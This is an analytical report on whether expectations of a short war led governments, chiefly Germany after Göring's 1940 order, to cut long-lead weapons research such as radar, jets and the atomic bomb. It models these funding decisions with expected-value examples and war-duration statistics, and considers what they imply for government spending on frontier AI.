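# Short-War Expectations and Neglected Weapons Research: Historical Cases and What They Imply for AI

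## The claim and the wartime background

A government that expects a war to end soon has a reason to stop research that would produce results only later. If the war drags on, it may need the weapons it gave up. The usual example is Germany in the Second World War. On 3 February 1940, five months into the war, the head of the German air force, Hermann Göring, ordered on Adolf Hitler's behalf an end to military research that would not be complete in 1940 or shortly afterwards. Von Kroge's *War Stop Research* describes the order. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Goering’s Big Bungle* (2008) draws the strongest conclusion from it, that Göring halted jet engine work because he thought the war would be over by 1941, and that German jet fighters might have entered service in 1943 if he had given that work top priority instead.

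The episode has an obvious moral for governments now deciding how much to spend on AI. But the moral follows only if several separate things are true, and it helps to write them out:

1. Leaders expected the war to be short.
2. Because they expected that, they cut research with a long lead time, meaning a long wait between committing serious money and having something usable in quantity.
3. The cuts starved programs that could otherwise have succeeded.
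4. Cutting them was the wrong choice on what leaders could have known then.
5. Governments deciding about AI today are in a relevantly similar position.

This report covers strategic technology programs, which are state-backed research efforts whose success could change the balance of power, such as radar, jet engines, long-range rockets or the atomic bomb. A cut-off rule is an instruction, like Göring's, to stop or defer any work that will not deliver by a set date.

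Premises 1 to 4 are historical, and each can be true of one program and false of another. Premise 2 is easy to overlook, but a leader can expect a short war and still close a laboratory for an unrelated reason, such as distrust of the people running it. Premise 4 is hard to judge fairly because everyone now knows that the war lasted until 1945. A division of resources is a misallocation only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time, so a minister who turns down a fifty-to-one gamble has not necessarily misallocated anything, even if the gamble later succeeds abroad. Premise 5 is an analogy and would need its own defence even if the history were beyond dispute.

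### Starvation, incapacity and crowding out

Most disputes about the cases concern premise 3, and they are usually about why a program lacked what it needed.

Starving a weapons program means withholding resources that the state had and that the program could have used to succeed. Suppose a navy employs four hundred engineers, and a team asks for forty of them for three years to finish a homing torpedo. The minister refuses, the forty engineers keep improving deck guns, and the navy never gets a torpedo that would have worked.

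A project fails from incapacity when the state lacks the materials, industry, people or knowledge it needs, whatever its leaders decide. Suppose the torpedo's battery needs silver, but the country mines none and an enemy blockade has closed its ports. The team can't build the battery even if the minister approves every request it makes.

Crowding out happens when a program loses money or people to the immediate needs of a war, even though nobody has decided against the program itself. For example, a minister might support a torpedo program and keep it on the approved list, but the army conscripts its junior technicians and its machine shop switches to repairing damaged destroyers. After eighteen months, only two elderly professors are left to do the research.

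Only starvation supports the argument from short-war expectations. Under incapacity, a leader who correctly foresaw a six-year war would have got the same result. Crowding out happens whether a government expects a long war or a short one.

Real cases tend to mix starvation, incapacity and crowding out. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), the Office of the Secretary of Defense's study of radar and atomic weapons, gives several reasons for the failure of the German atomic bomb. It cites Hitler's refusal to give the work more support, which sounds like starvation, but gives more weight to Germany's inability to muster enormous resources in the middle of a bitter war, which sounds like incapacity. It also describes army officials in 1942 keeping scientists for projects with a clear benefit to the war effort, which would be crowding out except that it was a deliberate decision.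 Two readers of this account could disagree about whether the leadership threw away a chance.

### When a quick victory stopped being plausible

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Britain and France declared war two days later. Little fighting followed in the west that winter. Göring gave his order after Germany had beaten Poland but before it had fought the French army. Between April and June 1940 Germany overran Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries and France, and drove the British army off the Continent. A short war was most believable over the next year, while Britain and its empire fought on without another great power as an ally.

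On 22 June 1941 Hitler attacked the Soviet Union in Operation Barbarossa. Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe* uses the unusually full record German commanders left to trace their expectations almost week by week. The generals thought the campaign would take eleven to fourteen weeks, including a three-week pause to resupply. On 3 July Franz Halder, the chief of the army's general staff, wrote in his diary that it was probably no overstatement to say the campaign had been won within fourteen days. By 11 August he was noting that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

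The doubts came and went after that. Hitler approved an assessment dated 1 September that allowed for the campaign continuing into 1942. The German army then captured huge numbers of prisoners around Kiev, and on 5 October its chief supply officer expected the last great Soviet collapse at any moment. On 24 October he wrote that the war could not end that year. Hitler conceded on 7 November that the army would not reach its farthest objectives in 1941. In early December the Red Army counter-attacked outside Moscow. Hitler ordered the German army on to the defensive on 8 December and declared war on the United States on 11 December.

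Stahel, in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany’s Defeat in the East*, puts the turning point earlier, arguing that German operations in the east had failed by the middle of August. The two accounts are compatible, since Stahel dates when victory became impossible and Megargee dates when commanders began to notice, which is what matters for premise 1. Even in December the high command gave up only on a quick victory. A planning document of 14 December was still based on the assumption that Germany could defeat the Soviet Union in 1942 and then hold off Britain and America indefinitely.

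So a German decision from 1940 or the first half of 1941 could easily have rested on the belief that the war was nearly won. A decision from mid-1942 is much harder to explain that way because by then, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the war seemed likely to continue for some time.

Stahel partly defends the early confidence, since no government at the time, including those of Germany's enemies, thought the German campaign likely to falter. Megargee is more critical. German intelligence put the Red Army at 2 million men when it had more than 5 million, and Megargee can find no explanation except racism for the assumption that the Soviet state would collapse after one defeat. The confidence also rested partly on need rather than evidence, because Hitler knew that the German economy required a short, victorious war.

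For Japan, a quick victory meant a negotiated peace rather than the conquest of the United States. According to the National WWII Museum, its leaders attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 hoping to destroy the American Pacific Fleet, dominate the region and then force such a peace. That hope was hard to sustain after Japan lost four aircraft carriers at the Battle of Midway in June 1942. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* treats the battle as the high-water mark of Japan's war, because Japan lost the general naval superiority it had held until then. The two fleets were now roughly equal, and the United States soon went on the offensive.

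It is less clear that Japan's leaders expected a short war than that Germany's did. John W. Whitman, a retired American army officer, writes that planners assumed a short war because Japan could not win a long one. Wada, in *Japanese Perspective of Total War*, reports that the army and navy officers in charge of operations predicted a long total war before it began. Both could be right if the planners prepared for a short war, the only kind they could win, while privately fearing a long one. In that case, the word "expected" in premise 1 oversimplifies what they thought.

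Germany kept fighting for more than five years after Göring's order. It had lost an entire army at Stalingrad by February 1943, and the western Allies landed in France in June 1944, but it did not surrender until 8 May 1945. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August 1945, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

### Radar, jet engines, missiles and the bomb

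Radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo from a ship or an aircraft. The delay gives the distance, and the direction of the aerial gives the bearing. Shorter waves allow smaller aerials and a sharper picture of the target. One American set that could detect aircraft nine miles away in April 1936 worked at 28.6 megahertz, a wavelength of about ten metres, and needed an aerial nearly 250 feet long. Radar with a wavelength under ten centimetres can fit inside a night fighter. Through the 1930s nobody could generate waves that short with enough power. British physicists solved the problem with the cavity magnetron, a type of vacuum tube that they first ran in February 1940, the same month as the German order. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, they did not really understand how it worked.

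A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas rush out of the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. The gas also spins a turbine that drives the compressor. According to Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born*, the German physicist Hans von Ohain was thinking about such engines as early as 1933 and had a car mechanic build the first one in his shop. Jets promised greater speed because propellers lose efficiency as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. But to withstand the heat, turbine blades need steel alloyed with metals such as nickel and chromium, and wartime Germany was desperately short of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that new submarines had a higher priority than jet engines, so the shortage was partly a choice.

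A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first minute or so and then coasts to its target along an arc, like a thrown stone. It carries its own oxygen, so it can climb out of the atmosphere, and it comes down too fast for any defence of the 1940s to stop. Its weak point then was accuracy, because a small error in speed or direction when the engine cut out made it miss by kilometres.

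The atomic bomb relies on fission, in which a neutron (one of the particles in an atom's nucleus) splits a nucleus into smaller parts and releases some of the energy inside it. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938. Each split also frees more neutrons. If, on average, more than one of those splits another nucleus, the reaction grows exponentially. By April 1939, a French team had published measurements showing that uranium released enough neutrons for this to happen.

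Natural uranium will not explode, however. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which splits readily, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). A bomb-maker can solve this by enrichment, or concentrating the uranium-235. Because the two forms are chemically identical, a plant has to sort them repeatedly by a weight difference of little more than 1%. Enrichment took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the last three years of the American bomb program.

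The alternative is to make plutonium. A nuclear reactor runs a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium, using graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission. Some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239, which also splits readily, and chemists can extract it because it is a different element. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost the Americans about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. But the plutonium bomb was far harder to design, because plutonium starts to react too early and fizzles unless explosives crush it inwards all at once.

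The United States built a working bomb six and a half years after the discovery of fission. The government was not seriously involved for the first half year and was only slightly involved for the next three years. In the last three, it spent more than a hundred times as much as it had before. The project cost $1.83 billion in total, about nine days of American war spending, and employed some 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Even so, the first test, on 16 July 1945, came ten weeks after Germany had surrendered.

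### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or programming, whereas older systems each did one.

Governments care about AI partly because the same model that helps a programmer can help an attacker. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on what such systems can do and the risks they carry, with advice from a panel to which 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each named a member. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* says the scientists are particularly alarmed by AI's ability to find security holes in software, and Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* also lists biological weapons as a concern.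 Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* reports that frontier systems are improving faster than the rules and checks governments apply to them, with consequences for national security and public services.

Ord, who wrote about the atomic bomb with AI in mind, warned against expecting the history to repeat itself. Among other differences, Ord foresaw that companies might do much of the work that competing national programs did in the 1940s. If so, a government that withholds its own money from frontier AI may affect the technology much less than Göring could affect a German laboratory.

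## How expected war length decides which research gets funded

Calling a wartime research cut a mistake requires some standard for the right decision. A simple one compares what a program costs with what it can be expected to bring. A program is worth funding if

*chance of being ready in time × value over the rest of the war + post-war value > cost*

The chance of being ready in time depends on whether the engineers succeed, how long they take, and how long the war lasts. Post-war value is what the technology is worth to the state after the current war. The cost includes whatever the same people and materials would have produced elsewhere. If forty engineers move from deck guns to a torpedo, the cost of the torpedo includes the improvements they would have made to the guns.

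### A worked example

Suppose a war will last five years with probability *p*, and otherwise one year. Developing a new weapon takes three years and 5 units of money and effort, and the weapon is certain to work. Each year of use is worth 10. In the long war the army has the weapon for years four and five, so it is worth 20. In the short war it arrives too late and is worth nothing. If we ignore post-war value for now, funding the whole program at the start has an expected gain of 20*p* − 5, which is positive when *p* is above 0.25.

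At *p* = 0.3 the government should therefore go ahead, since the expected gain is 6 − 5 = 1. But the most likely length of the war is still one year. A minister who plans on that length cancels the weapon, because it would arrive two years after the war ended.

Planning on the average length is no better than planning on the most likely one. At *p* = 0.3 the average is 2.2 years, which is also too short for a three-year program. A minister who used the average would not fund the program until *p* passed 0.625, while one who used the most likely length would fund it once *p* passed 0.5. All of the weapon's value comes from the chance that the war goes on much longer than usual, and a single figure for the war's length doesn't show that chance.

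At *p* = 0.1 the expected gain is 2 − 5 = −3, so the government is right to refuse. That decision is still right if the war then lasts five years and people point to the missing weapon, which would have been worth 20. A government that took this bet ten times would expect to lose nine times, spending 50 in total to gain 20.

The example optimistically assumes that the program is sure to work and takes three years. If it has only an even chance of working, *p* must be above 0.5, rather than 0.25, to justify full commitment. The threshold is also 0.5 if the program is sure to work but takes four years. So a minister can think a long war quite likely and still have good reason to turn down a doubtful project.

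### Paying in stages

Governments can also hedge, making a small early investment that keeps open the option of a large program later. Suppose the first year's work costs 1 unit, and the government spends the other 4 only if the war outlasts that year. It loses 1 if the war is short, but if the war is long it spends 5 and gets 20, as before. The expected gain is 16*p* − 1, so the hedge breaks even at *p* = 1/16, or about 6%. At *p* = 0.1 the hedge has an expected gain of 0.6, whereas full commitment has an expected loss of 3.

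This assumes that starting small causes no delay, which is unlikely for a team with a fifth of its budget. If the hedge delays the weapon by a year, the army has it only in year five. The expected gain drops to 6*p* − 1, and the break-even point rises to 1/6. At *p* = 0.1 the hedge has an expected loss of 0.4, and once *p* passes about 0.29 the government would do better to fund the full program from the start.

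Post-war value can also justify full commitment. At *p* = 0.1 the program falls 3 short of breaking even, so any post-war value above 3 makes it worth funding, provided the government finishes the work even if the war ends early.

| Choice | Expected gain at *p* = 0.1 | Expected gain at *p* = 0.3 | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | −3 | +1 | *p* = 0.25 |
| Hedge without delay | +0.6 | +3.8 | *p* ≈ 0.06 |
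| Hedge with a one-year delay | −0.4 | +0.8 | *p* ≈ 0.17 |
| Full commitment, post-war value of 4 | +1 | +5 | *p* = 0.05 |

The post-war value of research is easy to overstate, though. If the state could begin the same work after the war and lose little by waiting, most of that value does not depend on funding it during the war. A government that loses the war also may not survive to benefit from the research.

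### Three errors that lead to the same order

A government can go wrong with this rule in several ways. Its forecast may be biased. If ministers believe *p* is 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.3, they will reach the wrong answer even if they calculate correctly. Or they may have the right forecast but plan only for the most likely length of war, and so ignore a 30% chance of a long one. Or they may be right that *p* is 0.1 but forget that the technology would be worth 4 in peacetime.

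All of these ministers sign the same order, and so does a minister who judged correctly that a long war was unlikely and that the technology had little use in peacetime. It is therefore hard to infer the reasoning behind a cut-off rule, whether Göring's or those the Allies adopted, from the rule itself. Taken literally, such a rule gives no weight to anything that happens after its cut-off date, including the peace, but the people who wrote it may have believed that little would be lost.

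The two errors need different remedies. Better intelligence about the enemy would correct a biased forecast, but it wouldn't help a minister who already has the right odds and plans only for the most likely case.

### Expecting, hoping and gambling

Leaders who plan for a short war do not always expect one. *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025) reviews the research on the summer of 1914, the usual example of a mistaken short-war expectation, and concludes that there was no consensus among the generals on any side that they would win within months. German military leaders thought a long war entirely possible and perhaps likely. They planned rapid campaigns to avoid one, because their enemies had more people and wealth to draw on if the war dragged on. The Conversation's *Was Europe really ready for World War I?* also says that the belief in a short, victorious war was widespread only among people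 with no say in the decision to go to war.

The revision does not apply to everyone, since Morgan-Owen also reports that some people on the French and Russian side thought Britain could end the war within four months by cutting off German trade. But the German case shows that a plan for a short war is poor evidence that the planners expected one.

In the example, a leader who expects a short war thinks *p* is low. A leader who only hopes for one may think *p* is high, or may avoid thinking about it. A gambler can also think *p* is high, but commits everything to a short war because they have concluded that the country would lose a long one.

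Gambling on a quick victory changes the calculation in a way that the other two do not. If the country would lose a five-year war even with the new weapon, the weapon is worth less than 20 in that war and may be worth nothing. The opening offensive also becomes more valuable. If spending another 5 units on it would raise the chance of a quick victory, worth 100, by ten percentage points, that spending is worth 10 before costs, while the research program at *p* = 0.3 is worth at most 6. A government that gambles this way can therefore be consistent in cutting long-term research, even if going to war was a bad decision. The exception is a weapon powerful enough to make the long war winnable, which is why the atomic bomb is a harder case than a better gun sight.

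Private forecasts are the best evidence for telling these leaders apart, followed by preparations for a long war. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the German general staff in 1914, kept the army out of the Netherlands so that Germany could keep importing goods through a neutral country if the war continued. He would not have needed this precaution if he had been sure of winning by autumn. In Britain, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, proposed in mid-August 1914 to continue work on the large warships already under way, order new destroyers and submarines, and review the whole position after six months. This resembles the staged commitment in the example, although Churchill was hedging in the opposite direction. Morgan-Owen finds that British leaders generally assumed a long war.

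### How long wars actually last

A sensible forecast starts from a base rate, which is how often past wars have lasted a given time. One year and five years are reasonable lengths to plan around. A cost study that Brookings published before the 2003 Iraq War used both lengths, with the caveat that nobody knew what the war would be like. But the published figures on how often long wars happen differ widely.

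Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gave figures on how long wars last in *How Does It End?* It found that 26% of wars between states since 1946 ended in less than 30 days and another 25% in less than a year. The rest lasted over a decade on average.

Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) covers about two centuries and finds far fewer long wars. The median war lasted about four months, and only 28% lasted more than a year. *Durations of wars* (2026), a statistics blog post on freerangestats.info, finds a similar median of 139 days for wars from 1823 to 2003, and a mean of 408 days. The longest war in those data, the main phase of the Vietnam War, lasted 3,734 days, so the long wars in the data cannot average more than a little over ten years.

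The most likely explanation is that the datasets count different things. The blog post uses data from Correlates of War, whose *Inter-StateWars Codebook* (2023) requires sustained combat and at least 1,000 deaths among combatants within twelve months. Jensen took the durations from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts an armed conflict from 25 deaths in a calendar year and a war from 1,000. *How do wars end*, a 2026 literature review that uses the 25-death threshold, counts 52 interstate wars between 1946 and 2023. One of its examples is the border dispute between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which passed that threshold with a major battle in 2016 and dropped out of the data the next year.

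Low thresholds for what counts as a war bring in long, intermittent disputes. *The onset of peace*, a statistical study of data up to 2007 from the Uppsala program (UCDP), found that major wars tend to be shorter than minor ones. Start dates may matter even more. UCDP treats separate bouts of fighting over the same issue as one conflict, however many years separate them. Kreutz (2021), in *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook*, explains that one of the two recorded start dates is the first death in the whole conflict, which can come years before the fighting in question. Measuring from that date would make some wars look extremely long. Jensen does not say which date the calculation used, so this explanation is a guess, but the decade-long average is not a safe guide to how long a large war will last.

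The worked example depends on the share of wars that last about five years. freerangestats.info used data on past wars to forecast the length of the American and Israeli war with Iran, which had then lasted 74 days. About two thirds of past wars lasted at least that long, and 10% of those lasted at least 1,752 days, or nearly five years. So roughly 7% of all wars last nearly five years or more, which is slightly above the 6% at which the hedge breaks even and far below the 25% required for full commitment.

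A war is more likely to be long once it has already lasted a while. When Göring gave his order in February 1940, the war was 155 days old and had already outlasted the median war. About one in seven wars that pass the median last nearly five years. On the example's numbers, a hedge was clearly worth having by then, but full commitment was justified only if there was a better reason to expect a long war or the research had some post-war value.

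Nobody in 1940 could have consulted these data, which include the Second World War itself. *A deeper look at interstate war data* (Reiter, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) also reports a high number of coding errors in the Correlates of War list. More importantly, an average over all wars mixes the world wars with a four-day war between Honduras and El Salvador.

A planner should adjust the base rate to the war at hand. Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, found support for a model in which strategy, terrain and military capabilities help determine how long a war lasts. They also found that strategic surprise has little effect on average, so planners have little reason to expect a surprise attack to shorten a war. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* later corrected the model's reported accuracy figures and found that the model still beats a naive forecast.

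Even so, the adjustment is hard to make in advance. As Weisiger points out, Austria went to war in 1866 and again in 1914 in seemingly similar circumstances. The first war ended in less than two months, while the second lasted more than four years and killed millions.

Weisiger also finds that the 10% of wars that are both long and intense cause 86% of all battle deaths. New weapons could matter most in these wars, and planning for the typical war neglects them. The example values a year of use at 10 in any war, but a weapon is probably worth more in a war on that scale. If a year of use were worth 20, full commitment would break even at *p* = 0.125.

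### Why leaders are too optimistic

Several theories try to explain why leaders' forecasts might lean towards a quick victory. If the forecasts were merely uncertain, they would overestimate the length of wars as well as underestimate it.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". He blamed this disagreement on moods with no basis in fact: nationalist fervour, crowd psychology and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. If he is right, governments normally make biased forecasts at the start of a war, when they are most likely to be setting their research priorities.

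The main objection comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that two states can agree entirely about their relative strength and still fight because one misjudges how much the other is prepared to suffer. In one common account of Japan's decision in 1941, its leaders made this mistake about American willingness to fight a long war. A government can count the enemy's ships correctly and still make this mistake, which leads directly to a wrong estimate of how long the war will last.

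Fearon also explains how rational leaders could both be confident. Two states dividing $100, for example, can fight for it at a cost of $20 each, with the winner taking everything. If each has an even chance, war is worth $30 to either side, so both prefer any split that gives them more than $30 each. But if both are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can give both that much.

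Rival states could correct mistaken expectations about a war by sharing what they know, but each gains by bluffing or keeping its plans secret, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about both armies but no convincing way to share it.

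Weisiger argues that wars caused by mistaken expectations should end fairly soon, especially if the fighting is intense, because each side learns from battle what the other can do. This theory therefore doesn't easily explain wars that are both long and intense. Weisiger proposes that these are caused by a commitment problem, in which at least one side cannot trust the other to keep a peace agreement. Powell (2006) also treats commitment problems as a separate obstacle to a settlement.

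Weisiger's objection also suggests that a bad forecast does lasting harm to research when a government acts on it in a way that it cannot reverse, by breaking up a team or sending its members to the front. If battle corrects forecasts within months, as it did for the German generals in Russia, a bad forecast that leads only to reversible decisions need not do lasting harm to a three-year program.

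Dominic Johnson offers an evolutionary-sounding alternative, in which overconfidence is a "strategic instinct" that pays off in uncertain and dangerous situations. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) summarizes his view that overconfidence makes leaders seize opportunities and persevere through setbacks, although he accepts that too much of it causes miscalculation and needless wars. Such an instinct would explain why leaders remain optimistic despite experience. The main difficulty is that leaders can also go to war without being overconfident. Even the leaders of 1914 were pessimistic about how long the war would last and how much it would cost, and they fought anyway.

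The record of wins and losses cannot show whether leaders who started wars misjudged their chances or knowingly took a bad bet. Attackers won 55% of 79 large wars between 1815 and 1991, but only 33% of the 23 since 1945. Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, and treat an attacker's defeat as a sign of miscalculation. However, leaders who correctly put their chances at one in three would also lose about two-thirds of their wars.

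### Optimism about the weapons themselves

The bias described so far works against long research, but armed forces also tend to be too optimistic about what new technology will soon do for them, which encourages them to fund it. Lin applies Amara's Law, the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The American navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun that its backers called revolutionary. It cancelled the project in 2021 because the barrel wore out too fast and the gun needed more power than the navy's ships could supply. A former Air Force secretary had ranked an airborne laser as a possible equal of the atomic bomb and the jet engine, but it went into storage in 2011.

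The satellite navigation system GPS, by contrast, was funded even though the armed forces had not formally shown that they needed it. Government auditors criticised it for this in 1977, and at the start of the Gulf War in 1991 a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. Now almost every American military vehicle and weapon system relies on GPS.

Lin's examples are selected rather than drawn from a count of all programs, so they cannot show how often the optimists are wrong. Still, the pattern fits the decision rule. Overestimating the short run means assuming too short a lead time, and in the worked example a one-year slip doubles the required chance of a long war. Underestimating the long run means giving too little weight to post-war value. A government could easily make both mistakes at once, overspending on weapons that promise quick results and underfunding those that would be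 useful later.

Lin recommends funding programs in phases, with fixed points at which officials decide whether to continue, and having independent reviewers check the claims. The reviewers matter because program managers have an interest in sounding hopeful, since a program that loses its funding early can't prove itself. A cut-off rule strengthens that incentive, because a manager who would lose the program by admitting that it needs three years has a strong reason to promise it in one.

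## Germany's 1940 order to stop long research: radar and jet engines

When Göring gave his order in February 1940, Germany had beaten only Poland. Historians have disagreed since the 1950s about whether Germany's leaders expected a short war.

### The Blitzkrieg economy

Burton Klein, an American economist writing in 1959, and Alan Milward, a British historian writing in 1965, argued that Hitler ran a "Blitzkrieg economy", which armed Germany for a series of short campaigns and left the rest of its industry much as it was. Their main evidence was production statistics. German factories kept making plenty of consumer goods in the first years of the war, while arms output grew slowly. Arms output then roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944, despite heavy bombing, which suggests there had been a lot of slack. In September 1941 Hitler was so confident he had beaten the Soviet Union that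 he ordered large cuts in war production. If Klein and Milward are right, Göring's order simply applied a general policy to laboratories.

Overy, in *The Nazi Economy*, argues that Hitler drew the opposite lesson from Germany's defeat in 1918, that it had to prepare more thoroughly for the next great war. In June 1937 the American military attaché in Berlin was already reporting that the Germans were organising their whole economy for war. Most of these preparations pointed to a war in the mid-1940s or later. When war came in 1939, the factories were not ready, and an inefficient Nazi administration then made poor use of them. On this view, the slow growth in arms output was unintended.

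The production figures fit either explanation, since a factory may be half used because the government doesn't want more weapons or because it can't organise their production. Plans for a long war in 1945 also don't show what leaders expected from the war they started in 1939.

Adam Tooze, another historian of the German economy, comes closer to answering that question. In an interview with Rees, he described a rearmament under Hitler that Germany could not sustain. In autumn 1938 the air force planned to expand to 20,000 aircraft, which would have consumed about a third of gross domestic product every year in peacetime. By early 1939 the economy had reached its limits and the government had to cut arms production, just as Britain was starting to rearm in earnest. Hitler also believed in a Jewish conspiracy, run from Washington and Wall Street, that would put American industry behind Britain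 and France. He therefore concluded that Germany's chances were bad and would only get worse.

According to Tooze, Germany seemed to have no real way to win the war in September 1939. The head of the navy was in a suicidal mood, and Halder, the army's chief of staff, carried a loaded pistol to meetings with Hitler. Germany planned to win quickly on the continent, then use the time gained to build a navy and an air force that could fight Britain and America. The planners knew that they would lose the war if the attack on France failed.

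So when Göring gave the order, the German leadership seems to have resembled the gambler in the previous section more than a government that thought victory was close. Tooze's evidence is stronger for the generals and admirals than for Göring, who may have been more optimistic than they were.

Real confidence came after France fell in June 1940. Germany had beaten in weeks an enemy it had failed to beat in four years of the First World War, and its planners assumed that the Soviet Union would fall as quickly. Yet in another part of the interview, Rees and Tooze describe how Germany also began preparing for a long war at that time. In autumn 1940 and spring 1941 the air force drew up vast plans to match British and American air power. It would need synthetic rubber and fuel, so the chemical company I.G. Farben began a plant at Auschwitz that eventually cost 600 million marks, the largest single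 investment of the Nazi state. The army meanwhile planned to win in the east within the first 500 kilometres. By December 1941 the demands on industry conflicted so badly that the government gave the arms factories a long Christmas holiday to sort them out.

Premise 1 is therefore true of the eastern campaign in 1941 but doubtful for the war as a whole in February 1940. Göring gave the order that month, before the victory that made German leaders confident.

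### What the order covered

The best-supported version of the order is the one already given, dated 3 February 1940, with a deadline of 1940 or shortly afterwards. An online timeline, Back to Normandy's *On Wed. 07 Feb 1940 At a conference*, instead describes a conference on 7 February, chaired by Göring, at which the General Staff recommended that no research or development should continue unless it promised military results within four months. The timeline entry gives no source. Göring may have issued a directive on the 3rd and held a meeting about it on the 7th, but that is a guess.

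Four months from 7 February is early June, so work on a radar set due in November could have continued under the order of the 3rd but not under the four-month limit.

Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a third version, in which Göring ordered an end to jet engine development specifically. The magazine may be describing the order's presumed effect rather than its wording, since a general ban on slow research would have covered jets without naming them. It says Göring thought the war would be over by 1941, but cites no document for this. The deadline fits that belief and a gamble on the coming offensive equally well.

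Göring's subordinates may also not have known how long research took. According to *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness* (2021), a new airframe needed three to four years and a new engine four to five, and the officers who dominated the air force did not understand this. They demanded so many alterations to the Ju 88, an important bomber, that it went through 15,000 changes during development. An official who thinks an engine takes eighteen months will believe a one-year deadline does little harm. This error is separate from the three described earlier, and better information about the enemy would not have corrected it.

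### GEMA and the navy's radar

GEMA, the firm that developed the German navy's first operational radar, kept starting new projects despite the order, which had Hitler's authority behind it. Its research was going very well in 1940 and had produced more than 100 patent applications.

GEMA did lose research staff, though, because many people qualified to work on the new projects had to help manufacture and test radar sets or support them in the field. Some worked close enough to the fighting to be given arm-bands marked "Deutsche Wehrmacht" (German armed forces), so that the enemy would not mistake them for irregular fighters if it captured them. This crowding out would have happened without the order, and a longer war would have made it worse.

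GEMA's disobedience does not show that every firm disobeyed. GEMA was unusually well placed to ignore the order because its main customer was the navy. In July 1938 Göring was furious to learn that the navy had kept its excellent air-warning radar secret from the air force, and the navy replied that the air force could invent its own. A firm that depended on air force contracts might have found an order from Göring harder to ignore.

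### Why Germany fell behind in radar

Germany entered the war with the most technically advanced radar in the world, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Its engineers were the first to explore centimetre waves systematically. Rudolf Kühnhold, of the navy's signals research division, was experimenting at 13.5 centimetres in the early 1930s, but the transmitter was too weak and became unstable at higher power. In 1934 he asked the electronics company Telefunken for help, but Wilhelm Runge, who ran its receiver laboratory, thought the ideas were utopian and declined. The company GEMA then moved to wavelengths of around two metres in search of longer range, and built a working radar at those wavelengths.

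Other German researchers kept working on waves shorter than 50 centimetres through the 1930s and understood their advantages. But Germany was short of technical staff and lacked a powerful enough source of such waves, and in January 1939 an official decision concentrated all work on longer ones. This was the most damaging German decision about radar. It came almost eight months before the war and thirteen months before Göring's order, so it cannot have resulted from the order or from any forecast of how long the fighting would last.

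The order could still have discouraged anyone from reopening the question after 1940. A decision in early 1941 superficially resembles an example of this. Josef Kammhuber, who commanded Germany's night fighters, wanted a radar they could carry, and Runge proposed one with a wavelength of 20 centimetres. Officials replied that there was no time for experiments and told Telefunken to build on its existing 50-centimetre sets. The company was flying a prototype by summer, and the first night fighters equipped with the radar began operating in February 1942.

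That refusal fits a cut-off rule, but it probably had little to do with optimism about a short war. British bombers were already attacking Germany at night and Kammhuber needed something quickly, so even a government expecting ten more years of war might well have refused. Runge's design would also have used twice the wavelength of the new Allied sets, so approving it would not have closed the gap.

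Research that built on existing radar sets was very successful in this period. From mid-1940 the Germans enlarged the aerials of their early-warning radar but kept its 2.4-metre wavelength and circuits. This produced the Wassermann and Mammut, the best early-warning radars of the war until at least 1944. Production was a bigger constraint. By spring 1942 only a third of anti-aircraft guns had the radar meant for them.

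Germany also banned one line of research for fear of giving the enemy an idea. Its engineers knew that strips of foil dropped from aircraft would confuse radar, but the authorities forbade them to study the effect, fearing that research would lead to use and that the Allies would then copy it. The British held back their own foil for over a year out of the same fear. When they dropped it over Hamburg in July 1943, it temporarily blinded the German defences.

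### The radar set from Rotterdam

Germany learned by accident how far behind it was in radar. On 2 February 1943 it shot down a British bomber near Rotterdam carrying H2S, a centimetre-wave radar that showed the crew a rough map of the ground below. The British had used H2S on only one earlier bombing mission.

Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, traces what happened next using 525 pages of minutes from the committee the Germans set up to respond. The committee first met on 22 February, brought together industry and university scientists, and decided to build six copies of the British set. Bauer argues that copying was sensible because a new design would have taken at least a year even in good conditions.

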